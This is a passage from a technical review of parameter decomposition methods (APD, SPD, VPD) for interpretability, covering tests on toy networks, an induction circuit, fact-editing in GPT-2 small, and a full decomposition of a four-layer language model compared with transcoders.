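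They advise using more steps and a lower learning rate for deeper models, probably because the effect of a mask in one layer depends on the masks in the others. In the self-repair example, the error is $(1-m_1)(1-m_2)$, so lowering one mask has no effect on the error while the other is still 1. If eight layers could each make up the same shortfall, the error would be a product of eight such terms. With every mask at 0.5, the slope for each mask would be less than 0.01, compared with 0.5 for two layers. An optimiser that rescales gradients can partly compensate for this, but the search still has to adjust masks in many layers together. With a fixed number of steps, a deep model may therefore look more robust than it is, and a short search could miss a cross-layer mechanism with several backups.

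### An outside test of the removal losses

*Weights Read and Write Features* tests whether the removal losses are necessary. The paper applied a variant of VPD to one matrix in each of three pretrained models. The variant adds a loss that trains the active subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's own output. The experiment then dropped both the random and the adversarial removal losses.

The coherence score for the subcomponents was how often a language model, given five pieces of text, picked out the one that didn't activate the same subcomponent as the other four. Guessing would give a score of 0.2.

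| Model | Score with removal losses | Score without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The losses clearly helped in GPT-2 small. In the two larger models, the scores were slightly better without them, but those scores were all so close to chance that the differences are weak evidence about which version is better.

A second test deleted the subcomponents that most affected a chosen feature and measured how well the change was confined to that feature, as a ratio to the same measure for random deletion. Without the removal losses, the ratio for single features fell from 0.3 to 0.1 in GPT-2 small, from 0.7 to 0.4 in Gemma and from 1.1 to 0.4 in Qwen. The losses therefore seem to make editing more precise. Even with them, however, the edits were less precise than random deletion in GPT-2 small and Gemma, and only slightly more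 precise in Qwen.

The paper also added a removal loss to a transcoder it had recast as a parameter decomposition, and the coherence score fell from 0.54 to 0.18 in GPT-2 small and from 0.60 to 0.22 in Qwen. This loss used random masks that either kept or completely removed each unneeded part. It had no adversary because the adversarial version would have required a substantially different architecture. This test is much weaker than VPD's, so the result doesn't show that adversarial training would cause the same drop.

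The paper omits the removal losses from its method but suggests they could be valuable because they push the parts to work independently. It leaves open whether large models can be divided into parts that are independent in this sense, and whether this would have any benefit beyond easier editing. Its scores don't settle the matter, since they measure whether activations are coherent and edits are confined, not whether the output stays the same when several parts are removed together. The VPD comparison drops both removal losses at once, so it can't show how much the adversarial search contributes apart from the random masks.

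## Tests on small networks with known mechanisms

Nobody knows a language model's mechanisms in advance, so a decomposition of one can't be checked against them. Braun and colleagues therefore began with toy networks whose mechanisms they believed they could identify beforehand. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reused most of these networks and added harder ones. Both papers call the expected mechanisms the *ground truth*.

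### Who decides the right answer

Gradient descent produced the weights of most of these networks, so nobody designed their mechanisms. The researchers studied the task and the weights, then argued for one division of the weights into mechanisms. For the toy model of superposition, Braun and colleagues chose the division described earlier, with one rank-one matrix per feature, because it meets the conditions for a good decomposition.

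Although the argument is sensible, it relies on the same conditions that APD optimises. A match shows that the optimisation can reach the intended solution, but not that the conditions identify mechanisms. Showing that would require an independent way to recognise a mechanism.

The expected answer has also changed after the fact. For one network's output matrix, the APD paper reported about 100 parts as the right answer, but the SPD paper later argued for a single part. Only one of the networks below had a division its designers fixed beforehand, by setting every weight by hand.

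In the first three rows of the table, "direction" is the average cosine similarity between the columns of the true matrix and the best-matching columns among the components, and "size" is the average ratio of their lengths. A perfect match scores 1 on both.

| Network | Task | Expected parts | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 5 features in 2 dimensions | Compress the features, then recover them | 5 | Direction 0.998, size 0.893 | Direction 1.000, size 0.993 |
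| Superposition, 40 features in 10 dimensions | Same | 40 | Direction 0.996, size 0.935 | Direction 1.000, size 1.010 |
| Both of the above with an identity matrix in the middle | Same | 5 + 2 and 40 + 10 | Failed | Direction 1.000 in both, size 0.992 and 1.031 |
| One MLP with 50 neurons | x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs | 100 in the input matrix, disputed in the output matrix | About 100 in each matrix, some mixing two functions | 100 in the input matrix, output matrix left whole |
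| Two MLPs with 25 neurons each | Same | Same, spread over both layers | As above, with more mixing | As above, but sensitive to the random seed |
| Three MLPs with 17 neurons each | Same for 102 inputs | 102, spread over three layers | Struggled | 102, but sensitive to the random seed |
| Hand-built, two MLPs | Add up to four curves | 4 | Roughly right in the best run | No reported run |
| Transformer with two attention layers | Find and copy an earlier token | A two-step circuit | No reported run | Circuit recovered |

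### Features squeezed into fewer dimensions

The toy model of superposition computes

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b),$$

so it uses $W$ to compress the features and the same matrix, transposed, to recover them. Each feature is on in 5% of inputs, with a random value between 0 and 1.

APD found the right directions but made the columns about a tenth too short in the smaller network. Since its components still added up to $W$, the missing tenth must have been in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that features interfere so much in two dimensions that each component learned small amounts of the others' columns to reproduce the resulting noise. The smaller network was also harder to decompose. APD worked on it only when they computed the attributions from the components' own network instead of the target model, a change that did not help elsewhere.

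SPD had almost no shrinkage, and its results held across random seeds. This fits the explanation that APD's shrinkage came partly from its penalty on the size of the weights, since SPD penalises importances instead.

A single APD component equal to the whole of $W$ would also score 1 on both measures, because each column is compared only with its best match in any component. The scores alone therefore don't establish that APD separated the features, and the evidence for that comes from plots of the individual components. SPD is less likely to score well by accident because its pieces are rank-one matrices. All columns of a rank-one matrix lie along one line, so one piece can't match two columns that point in different directions.

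This network is also a weak test of whether the method can join layers in one component, because its two steps use the same weights. Any component that covers the first step therefore also covers the second.

The version with an added identity matrix, $\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top I W x + b)$, tests whether a method produces extra parts. The identity matrix copies the compressed vector unchanged, like the copying layer discussed earlier. In the smaller network, SPD could use 20 subcomponents per matrix but kept only seven in total, five for the features and two for the identity matrix. In the larger network, it kept 50. Both totals match the expected number. Bushnaq and colleagues report that in other toy networks, too, giving SPD or VPD more subcomponents than it needs doesn't increase the number in use.

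### One hundred functions with fifty neurons

The next network has to compute more functions than it has neurons. Each of its 100 inputs is nonzero 1% of the time, with nonzero values between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix gives each input its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. One MLP with 50 neurons reads the stream and adds its output back, and the transpose of the random matrix maps the sum to 100 outputs. The target for each input is $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$. The stream already carries $x_i$, so the MLP only has to compute $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$.

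A network could give one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignore the other 50. The trained network instead treated all 100 inputs about equally and reached a lower loss. For an input of 1, it returned roughly 1.6 instead of 2. Braun and colleagues think it undershoots because scaling up the right output would also scale up the errors in the other 99 outputs.

The test compared APD's decomposition with the target network neuron by neuron. A neuron's *contribution* to a function is how strongly it reads the input multiplied by how strongly it writes to the matching output. APD started with 130 components to allow for some becoming inactive during training, as usually happens. For each input, it found a component whose neurons contributed in nearly the same proportions as in the target network, though somewhat more weakly.

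The researchers then removed half of the components at random. The error usually rose only a little if they kept the components that the active inputs needed, but it rose a lot if they removed those components. Even in the first case, the errors formed two clusters, because some components also held part of a second function.

Much of this is due to $k$, the number of components that APD keeps per input. Both errors described earlier appeared. With $k$ at 1.28, APD spread some functions over several components. With $k$ at 1, this happened less, but more components computed two whole functions. Restricting every component to rank one in each matrix nearly solved both problems in the two-layer version of the network, and SPD later included a similar restriction.

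SPD split the input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each input, and their contributions closely matched the network's. But this run allowed only 100 subcomponents per matrix, so it couldn't have found more. The two-layer and three-layer runs are better evidence about the number of subcomponents, since they allowed 400 and 500.

### The dispute over the output matrix

The two methods gave different results for the output matrix, which turns the 50 neurons' activations into a vector in the stream. APD found about 100 parts, one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents, and a single active input made many of them important at once. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* interprets these 50 as one component of rank 50, and says that both results had at first seemed possible.

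Linear algebra supports SPD's answer. The input matrix acts on a stream of 1,000 numbers, which has room for 100 independent directions, so each of 100 pieces can respond to one input and not to the other 99. The output matrix acts on only 50 numbers. Each function produces its own pattern of neuron activations, and with 100 patterns in 50 dimensions, each pattern is generally a weighted sum of others. A piece that did not respond to the other 99 patterns therefore could not respond to its own. The output matrix cannot be split perfectly into 100 such pieces, although an approximate split with some interference is still possible.

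SPD produced a result similar to APD's when the penalty on importances was too strong. It split the output matrix into about 100 pieces, many with small importances for functions other than their own, and the reconstruction error was high. With too weak a penalty, several pieces of the input matrix became important for the same input. The paper shows one intermediate setting that gives the expected result, but a researcher who didn't know what to expect would have had to choose the penalty strength by other signs, such as the reconstruction error.

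As described earlier, the splitting under a strong penalty largely disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues stopped allowing slightly negative masks. This makes the single rank-50 component more credible, because SPD's main evidence for a finer split seems to have been an artifact of the training procedure.

### The same functions over two and three layers

To test APD on mechanisms that span layers, Braun and colleagues split the 50 neurons equally between two MLPs and kept the task the same. Starting with 200 components, APD found components with large contributions in both layers. These mostly matched the network's individual functions, but more mixed two functions than in the one-layer network.

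SPD works on each matrix separately, so here it had to find the two halves of a function independently. It split each layer's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, and each input on its own made one subcomponent important in each layer. The two output matrices together contained 50 subcomponents, which were all important for every input. The pattern was the same in the three-layer network, which has 51 neurons and 102 functions. According to the paper, SPD handled this network where APD had struggled, although SPD's runs on both the two-layer and three-layer networks depended on the random seed. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' contributions were also slightly but consistently too large. The paper has no definite explanation, but suggests that poorly chosen settings may be the cause, since the one-layer and three-layer networks did not have this problem.

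*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* concludes that SPD can identify mechanisms that span several layers, although SPD found the pieces and the researchers joined them. They knew that each function had its own input, so they could switch on one input at a time and see which pieces responded. Clustering methods have since been tried on synthetic networks where the grouping has to be inferred from the data.

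The joined output matrices are weaker evidence for a cross-layer mechanism than the joined input matrices. Any two matrices that the network needs on every input will pass a test based on shared activity, even if they are unrelated. The description-length argument supports calling them one component, but it doesn't require that one layer use what the other computed.

The functions don't require the layers to work in sequence either. Both layers can read $x_i$ from the stream and each add part of the ReLU, so they can work almost in parallel. A test of layers that work in sequence needs a different task.

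### A network built by hand

Braun and colleagues built a two-layer network by hand. Its inputs are a number $x$ between 0 and 5 and four switches, each on 5% of the time. Each switch controls a curve made of a cosine, a sine and a constant with random coefficients, and the output is the sum of the curves whose switches are on. Ten neurons approximate each curve with straight segments. These neurons are spread randomly across the two layers, so each curve is complete only at the end of the network.

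The correct decomposition therefore has four components, and no neuron serves more than one of them. APD did worse here than on the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, although this case ought to be easier. Its best run put some of the write weights of two components into other components. It also gave components nonzero weights where the target model had none, and slight changes to the settings made the results very different.

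Despite these errors, the selected components reproduced all four curves almost perfectly. A decomposition can therefore produce good outputs even when it divides the weights partly wrongly, and the mistakes here could be detected only because the correct division was known. The authors suspect that hand-set weights are unusually hard for APD, which would make the failure less relevant to trained networks, but their only evidence is this one example.

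### An induction circuit in two attention layers

Christensen and Smith tested SPD on a task in which one layer must use another's result. They trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. Its inputs are sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 128. In each sequence, a special token, S, appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed the first S.

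One attention layer can't do this. The final S can look for a token with a particular identity or position, but nothing stored at "r" shows that S came just before it. The model needs two steps:

1. In the first layer, "r" attends to the token before it and copies the information that this token was S.
2. In the second layer, the final S looks for a token that carries this information, finds "r" and copies its identity.

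Researchers call this an *induction circuit*. It is a cross-layer mechanism in the strict sense, because the second step searches for the first step's output.

SPD could use 100 subcomponents in each of the six query, key and value matrices. It used 16 in all:

| Matrix | Where its subcomponents are important | Average number important there | Number used in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 query | "r" | 1.0 | 1 |
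| Layer 1 key | First S | 1.0 | 1 |
| Layer 1 value | First S | 1.0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 query | Final S | 1.0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 key | "r" | 1.0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 value | "r" | 5.1 | 11 |

These are the places where the two-step circuit predicts activity, except that the first-layer key subcomponent was also important at about 18% of other tokens. The second-layer value matrix needs several subcomponents because it has to convey which of 128 tokens "r" is, and a rank-one subcomponent can pass on only one number.

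Christensen and Smith also worked out how "r" finds the S before it. The first-layer key subcomponent matches each token's position with the next one, so the token at position 21 can find the token at position 20. When they left the position out of the query at "r", the attention from "r" to S fell from 1.0 to 0.09, which is direct evidence for the first step.

When each subcomponent was kept only in proportion to its importance, the decomposed model's output closely matched the original's, with an error of about 0.0001. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because training directly minimized this error, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that doing so almost guarantees good reconstruction. They had not yet introduced adversarial masks, so the induction circuit has not been tested with them.

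The first layer's attention pattern also differed noticeably from the original's, with a divergence of 0.385 compared with 0.002 in the second layer. This may be harmless. A head that finds the previous token by position probably does so for every token, but only the result at "r" affects the answer. SPD can drop the rest, which leaves attention spread evenly at those tokens. But the average divergence doesn't show whether the pattern at "r" was right. The authors say that ground truth is hard to establish even for toy transformers, and that their evidence comes largely from ablations.

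Even so, this is the best evidence from a toy model for cross-layer mechanisms, because the task requires the layers to work in sequence. The task involves a single circuit that runs on every input, so SPD had to remove unused weights but did not have to separate the circuit from others in the same layers.

### Does the compressed network compute in superposition?

The network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons was meant to resemble real networks, which may compute more functions than they have neurons. Researchers call this *computation in superposition*. Braun and colleagues suspected that their network's solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, but they could not settle the question, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

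Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the network's low loss to its random input directions. These are not exactly perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so an input of 1 leaks about 0.03 into each of the other outputs. Because the training targets don't contain this leakage, the MLP has to cancel it. In effect the MLP learns

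$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ mixes the inputs, instead of the ReLUs alone.

A simplified case shows how mixing can help a network with too few neurons. ReLU($x$) is the sum of $x/2$ and $|x|/2$. The simplified case keeps only the linear part, $x/2$, for two inputs, and the network has capacity for one direction. Without mixing, both directions must be scaled by 0.5, and ignoring one leaves a squared error of 0.25. If $M$ mixes each input into the other's target with a weight of 0.3, the direction (1, 1) must be scaled by 0.8 and (1, −1) by only 0.2. The network can then handle the first direction and ignore the second, which leaves a squared error of only 0.04.

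The trained network seems to do something similar. Bhagat and colleagues found that its neurons read and write mostly within the 50 directions in which $M$ raises the target. They also tested the network without the mixing. A simple solution, an MLP that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the others, has an average loss of 0.083 per function. With $M$ set to zero, the trained MLP no longer beat this on sparse inputs. When they took a network trained with the mixing and continued training it without the mixing, its loss returned to that of the simple solution, so the mixing had not merely helped training find a better solution.

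The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and, as Shi and colleagues note in their summary of the dispute, peaked at a scale of about 0.03. That is about the size of the overlaps in the original network. There is strong evidence that mixing produces the advantage, but exactly how the network uses the mixing is still unclear, since a solution that Bhagat and colleagues built from $M$ alone beat the simple baseline but not the trained network.

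This undermines the claim that APD and SPD separated 100 computations in superposition, but it doesn't make their decompositions wrong. When an input is zero, the weights that multiply it have no effect, whatever the network computes from the other inputs. One piece per input therefore satisfies the conditions for the input matrix even if the network isn't computing 100 ReLUs. Finding 100 pieces rather than 50 does show that the network responds to all the inputs, but much of the result follows from how the inputs are distributed.

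The two-layer and three-layer networks use the same kind of random directions, so the objection probably applies to them too, although Bhagat and colleagues analysed only one layer. These networks still spread their response to each input over several layers, and SPD found the pieces. But the results on these networks can't show that SPD separates cross-layer mechanisms that compute in superposition. The objection doesn't affect the toy model of superposition, the hand-built network or the induction circuit.

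### A replacement test

A small change to the task seems to produce the behaviour that the original network lacked. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing, and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. This penalises large errors much more heavily, so the network gets a lower loss by computing all of the functions slightly wrongly than by ignoring half of them.

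Their network learned 50 functions and ignored the other 50 when trained on squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. Each input switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve such sets. To check that the set of active neurons identifies the function, they took the activations that one input produced and placed them on another input's neurons. The largest output was then always the one for the second input.

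They could describe most of the network with these sets and three numbers: a weight for neurons in the set, a weight for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. A network built this way had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, whereas computing half of the functions perfectly gave 28 times the loss. This description is a much firmer basis for a ground truth than the original network had, because somebody worked out the mechanism without parameter decomposition.

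Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim intend to test APD, SPD and other methods on this network, but had not reported results when they published in July 2026. Because the network has only one hidden layer, even a success would not show whether the methods can isolate mechanisms that span several layers. They ask whether superposition would still arise in a network with several layers, and whether anyone could still work out the solution.

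### What success on toy networks can't show

The toy networks make it unusually easy to tell mechanisms apart. In the MLP networks, each function has its own input, and each input is active 1% of the time, independently of the others. For any two functions, there are therefore many examples in which only one is active. When a network processes text, its mechanisms are often active together, so a method that relies on such examples may have far fewer of them.

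Most of these networks also have no backup mechanisms. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* includes a toy model that does, to test whether decompositions omit mechanisms. In the earlier example of saturated attention, one component supplied a token's entire score of 10. If two mechanisms each supply that much, either one is enough, so removing the other hardly changes the output. The removal condition requires the method to keep one of them, but the penalty on importances favors dropping the other.

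In the experiment, the decomposition missed many attention subcomponents, and equivalent ones appeared in the delta components, which hold whatever the method treats as unneeded. According to the paper, no current version of parameter decomposition has dealt with this problem, including versions that use the full training data. A decomposition of a cross-layer mechanism could therefore list one layer's part and omit a backup in another.

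Another reason for caution is that SPD's random masks later caused problems in language models, and the toy tests had given little warning of them.

Decomposition methods can also be tested on known mechanisms inside real models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* suggests checking the embedding matrix, which turns each token into a vector and so should have one mechanism per token. It also suggests inserting an identity matrix into a language model and checking whether the method recovers it as a single component. Each of these checks involves only one matrix. To test whether a method can find cross-layer mechanisms, researchers could plant a known circuit with parts in two layers and leave the rest of the network as complicated as usual.

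## Evidence from language models

Christensen and Smith, who recovered the induction circuit, also tried SPD on GPT-2 small, a pretrained language model with 12 layers. Their only data were two sentences, "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf" and a matching one about Kobe Bryant and basketball. GPT-2 small predicts the last word of each correctly.

### Two facts in GPT-2 small

It isn't entirely clear which weights the experiment covered. The paper describes it as a decomposition of GPT-2 small and discusses attention matrices, while Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as SPD applied to a single layer. The main findings all come from the first layer's MLP.

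SPD could use 768 subcomponents per matrix, and 96 in total were active on the two sentences. In the first MLP, two subcomponents were active only in the basketball sentence, at the tokens "obe" (from "Kobe") and "Bryant". One was active only at "Woods". To test these, Christensen and Smith edited the original matrix:

$$W \leftarrow W - (\hat{u}^\top W \hat{v})\,\hat{u}\hat{v}^\top.$$

Here $\hat{v}$ and $\hat{u}$ are the subcomponent's unit-length read and write directions. After the edit, the matrix maps an input along $\hat{v}$ to an output with no component along $\hat{u}$.

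Editing out the "Woods" direction sharply lowered the probability of "golf" and had little effect on "basketball". The probability of "basketball" was harder to lower, and it fell most with edits for both "obe" and "Bryant". Christensen and Smith suggest this is because "Kobe" alone already evokes basketball, whereas "Tiger" usually isn't a person's name. The golf edit did not work in reverse, since the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. The edits had little effect on 100 other short facts written by GPT-5.

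Earlier work had placed such facts nearer the middle of the network, because edits there can change them. Christensen and Smith removed the entire MLP where editing works best, and the model could still predict "basketball", so an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. But Christensen and Smith didn't trace how the association gets from the first MLP to the output, so at most they found the beginning of a cross-layer mechanism.

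Two sentences are also very little data for a decomposition. They leave most of each matrix unused, and training can use the unused subcomponents to build a shortcut, typically in the last layer, that produces the two sports directly. Christensen and Smith often saw this and discouraged it with losses that replace a random subset of layers and leave the others intact, so that a shortcut can't depend on any particular layer.

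Another problem is that the activations from two sentences fill only a small part of the space that a matrix normally reads. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* points out that the subcomponents can take any form outside this part. It reports a decomposition of this kind on another 12-layer model, using the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Ablating any one of the subcomponents badly disturbed the model on other text. Christensen and Smith's edits may have avoided this because the strength of an edit depends on the original matrix and not on the subcomponent's size. However, they did not test general text or adversarial masks.

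### A whole four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained their four-layer model on the Pile, a large public collection of text and code, and decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices. They left out the embedding matrix and the unembedding matrix, which turns vectors into predictions. Of the 38,912 subcomponents that VPD could use, 9,972 were "alive", meaning their average importance was above one millionth. On average, 205 subcomponents were active on each token, or between eight and nine per matrix.

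| Layer | Alive subcomponents | Active per token |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |

The second layer has unusually few alive subcomponents in its query matrix (15) and key matrix (48), although both matrices are 768 by 768. The layer may do less than the others, or VPD may have dropped mechanisms that have backups elsewhere, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which.

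Many subcomponents in this layer's attention matrices have recognisable roles. One query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be", and one value subcomponent responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Most query and key subcomponents have some weight in all six heads, and none is confined to a single head. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as weak evidence for computations that span heads, because a subcomponent covers the whole matrix by default and nothing forces its weights in any head to zero. The ablations of previous-token attention described earlier are much stronger evidence.

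To measure how well the pieces reproduce the model, they ran it on held-out text with different masks and without the delta components:

| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0, at full strength | 2.94 | 11.8% |
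| Importance above 0.1, at full strength | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5, at full strength | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how much of its training the target model had completed when its loss matched the masked model's. A value of 8% means that the masked model predicts about as well as the target model did after 8,000 of its 100,000 training steps.

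This measure makes the damage look severe when a model has had a long training run. Loss falls quickly at first and then flattens, so late in training a small difference in loss corresponds to a great deal of compute. Here an increase of only 0.01 is equivalent to an 18% reduction in total compute. The target model saw about 52 billion tokens, or nearly 800 per parameter, so its curve was probably very flat by the end. The damage looks milder when measured directly. A loss of 3.02 means the masked model gives the correct token, on a geometric average, about 73% of the probability that the target model gives it.

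Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one comparable figure, which is for GPT-4. A sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents recovered 10% after replacing the activations at one layer. VPD recovers a similar share while replacing every layer. But the comparison assumes that both models were trained with similar efficiency, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge, and it is only a rough guide because the models differ so much in size.

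Random masks give a lower loss than the needed subcomponents alone because they keep about half of the supposedly unneeded material. Restoring all of it lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.72. The subcomponents that VPD marks as unneeded on a token therefore still help the prediction together, and an explanation that uses only the 205 active ones omits their contribution. The long adversarial searches described earlier can do far more damage than any of the masks in the table.

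### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the four-layer model. They replaced all four MLPs at once and compared the rise in prediction loss with the number of active parts. A fair count is difficult because VPD uses two matrices per MLP and one cross-layer latent can write to several layers, so they counted in three ways: active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed MLP, and total parameters in the active parts. VPD had the lowest loss at a given sparsity by all three counts.

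However, VPD is trained to preserve the network's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to match each MLP's own output, so a test based on the final output favours VPD. VPD was also trained on about 13 billion tokens, and the transcoders on 500 million.

In a second comparison, the transcoders too learned to preserve the final output. When all the MLPs have been replaced, each transcoder can read either the original model's residual stream or the modified stream, which carries errors from the replacements before it. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders under each condition and tested them under both. For per-layer transcoders, the rise in loss was as follows:

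| Method | Tested on the original stream | Tested on the modified stream |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on the modified stream | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD no longer clearly outperforms transcoders. The best transcoders match or outperform it under the condition they were trained for, but perform very badly under the other. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, a transcoder trained on the modified stream learns to correct the errors of earlier transcoders as well as to imitate its own MLP. This matters for mechanisms that span layers because a replacement that works only alongside particular errors in other layers doesn't describe what its layer does in the original model.

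VPD is steady partly because its training masks random subsets of matrices, which resembles both test conditions. This doesn't make the steadiness less useful, but a kind of replacement not used in training would make the test more demanding.

The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents, as measured by intruder detection, the test described earlier in which a language model has to pick out the one text that doesn't activate a given part. VPD scored much better when a subcomponent counted as active only if its importance was above 0.1. With this threshold, it was competitive with normally trained transcoders and ahead of those trained on the final output. The threshold seems reasonable, since dropping the weaker activations raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

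### Capacity and random seeds

A larger transcoder tends to replace one broad latent with several narrow ones, a problem called *feature splitting*. To test whether VPD does the same, Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. In every run, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were alive, meaning they activated at least once per million tokens. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. In the transcoders, by contrast, the number of alive latents grew almost in proportion to the number available.

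They then looked for matches between small and large versions of each method, requiring a cosine similarity above 0.5 between write directions. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents for VPD. The flat count is better evidence than this low rate of multiple matches, because subcomponents from separate VPD runs often don't match closely, which by itself makes multiple matches unlikely.

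Runs that differed only in their random seed show how loose the matching is:

| Method | Average similarity to the closest match in another run |
|---|---|
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD before training | 0.13 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained normally | 0.81 |
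| Cross-layer transcoder, trained normally | 0.61 |

VPD is therefore much more consistent between runs than chance, but less consistent than ordinary transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They suspect that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions, in which case two runs could differ and both be faithful. Nobody has shown that this explains the differences between these runs, so the same uncertainty would apply to any cross-layer mechanism assembled from the pieces of a single run.

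### Editing the model

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent in the third layer's MLP that is active when the model is about to complete an emoticon, for instance after a colon. They added the vector that raises the probability of the token "o" to the subcomponent's write direction. The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

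The manual edit was compared with low-rank adapters, which are small trained additions to a weight matrix and a standard way to fine-tune a model with limited computing resources. The adapters learned to predict "o" in the same places while leaving the surrounding predictions alone. With ten training examples, an adapter disturbed nearby tokens less than the manual edit did, but it disturbed the rest of the text more. With 947 examples, adapters disturbed both less than the manual edit did.

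Bushnaq and colleagues say the edit was the first technique they tried, and that they picked the example because few subcomponents seemed to deal with emoticons. A better write direction might avoid disturbing the next layer. The manual edit needs no training, which could help where labelled examples are scarce. In this case, the researchers used the subcomponent to find examples for the adapters, selecting the places where it was important.

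Others have started to use the published decomposition. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, used it to compare ways of grouping subcomponents. In the hackathon project *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, the author fine-tuned the model through its subcomponents and got better results when training only the one whose description mentioned German and nothing else. This result is encouraging but anecdotal, and like the emoticon edit, it concerns one piece of one matrix.

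### What a full decomposition costs

VPD's importance network, as noted earlier, is about eight times the size of the target model. Each of its eight layers has 8,192 neurons, so without small terms such as biases its number of parameters is

$$\underbrace{27{,}648 \times 2{,}048}_{\text{input: 57 million}} + \underbrace{8\,(4 \times 2{,}048^2 + 2 \times 2{,}048 \times 8{,}192)}_{\text{eight layers: 403 million}} + \underbrace{2{,}048 \times 38{,}912}_{\text{output: 80 million}} \approx 540 \text{ million}.$$

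That is 19 times the 28 million weights that VPD decomposed.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token by the usual rule of thumb. This gives a rough estimate of $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations for training the target model. The importance network had eight times the parameters and was trained on a quarter of the tokens, so its training took about twice as many operations, or $4 \times 10^{19}$, not counting the masked runs of the target model.

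If the importance network grew in proportion to the target model in both width and depth, the ratio would stay at 19, and a model with 7 billion decomposed weights would need an importance network with about 130 billion weights. It might not have to grow that fast. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest making it between half and twice as deep as the target model, but say they have explored this choice less than some others. They also expect better designs to predict importance more accurately.

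Tuning adds to the compute required, because finding good settings takes several runs. Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model. The weight on the minimality loss, the main learning rate and the learning rate of the adversarial search need the most work. The weight on the frequency loss, the number of subcomponents and the penalty on the delta components usually need less. The number of subcomponents only needs to be roughly right. They recommend starting with too many, seeing how many stay alive, and then choosing a number within about a factor of two of that.

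The same team decomposed a two-layer model trained on the SimpleStories dataset and found its subcomponents cleaner than those of the four-layer model. The models differ in both depth and training text, so either could explain why the four-layer model was harder to decompose. If depth is the cause, that would be a problem for isolating mechanisms that span many layers.

### Decomposing a model for selected inputs

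*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* saves compute by decomposing only what the model uses on certain inputs and leaving the rest in the delta components. The method also trains the subcomponents on general text so that they don't affect other behaviour, which training on two prompts alone can't achieve.

The paper applied the method to the same four-layer model, targeting CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and returned 1,638 subcomponents, with about 90 active per token. Reconstruction was at least as good as in the full decomposition. A model with only these subcomponents still predicted CSS fairly well, with a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original model. The divergence was 2 or more on every other language tested, and in English the model tended to predict "the" by default.

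Removing the model's ability to handle CSS is harder, since much of what handles CSS also handles other text. Some subcomponents were surprisingly specific, though. One was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, and ablating it harmed the model's performance only on CSS.

The true mechanisms are unknown, so the paper checked whether its results were consistent. A joint decomposition for the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" gave 77 subcomponents, 69 of which closely matched subcomponents from separate decompositions of the two prompts. Of those 69, 18 appeared only in the numpy decomposition, 19 only in the pandas decomposition, and 32 in both. Two runs with different seeds also agreed well, especially on the read directions.

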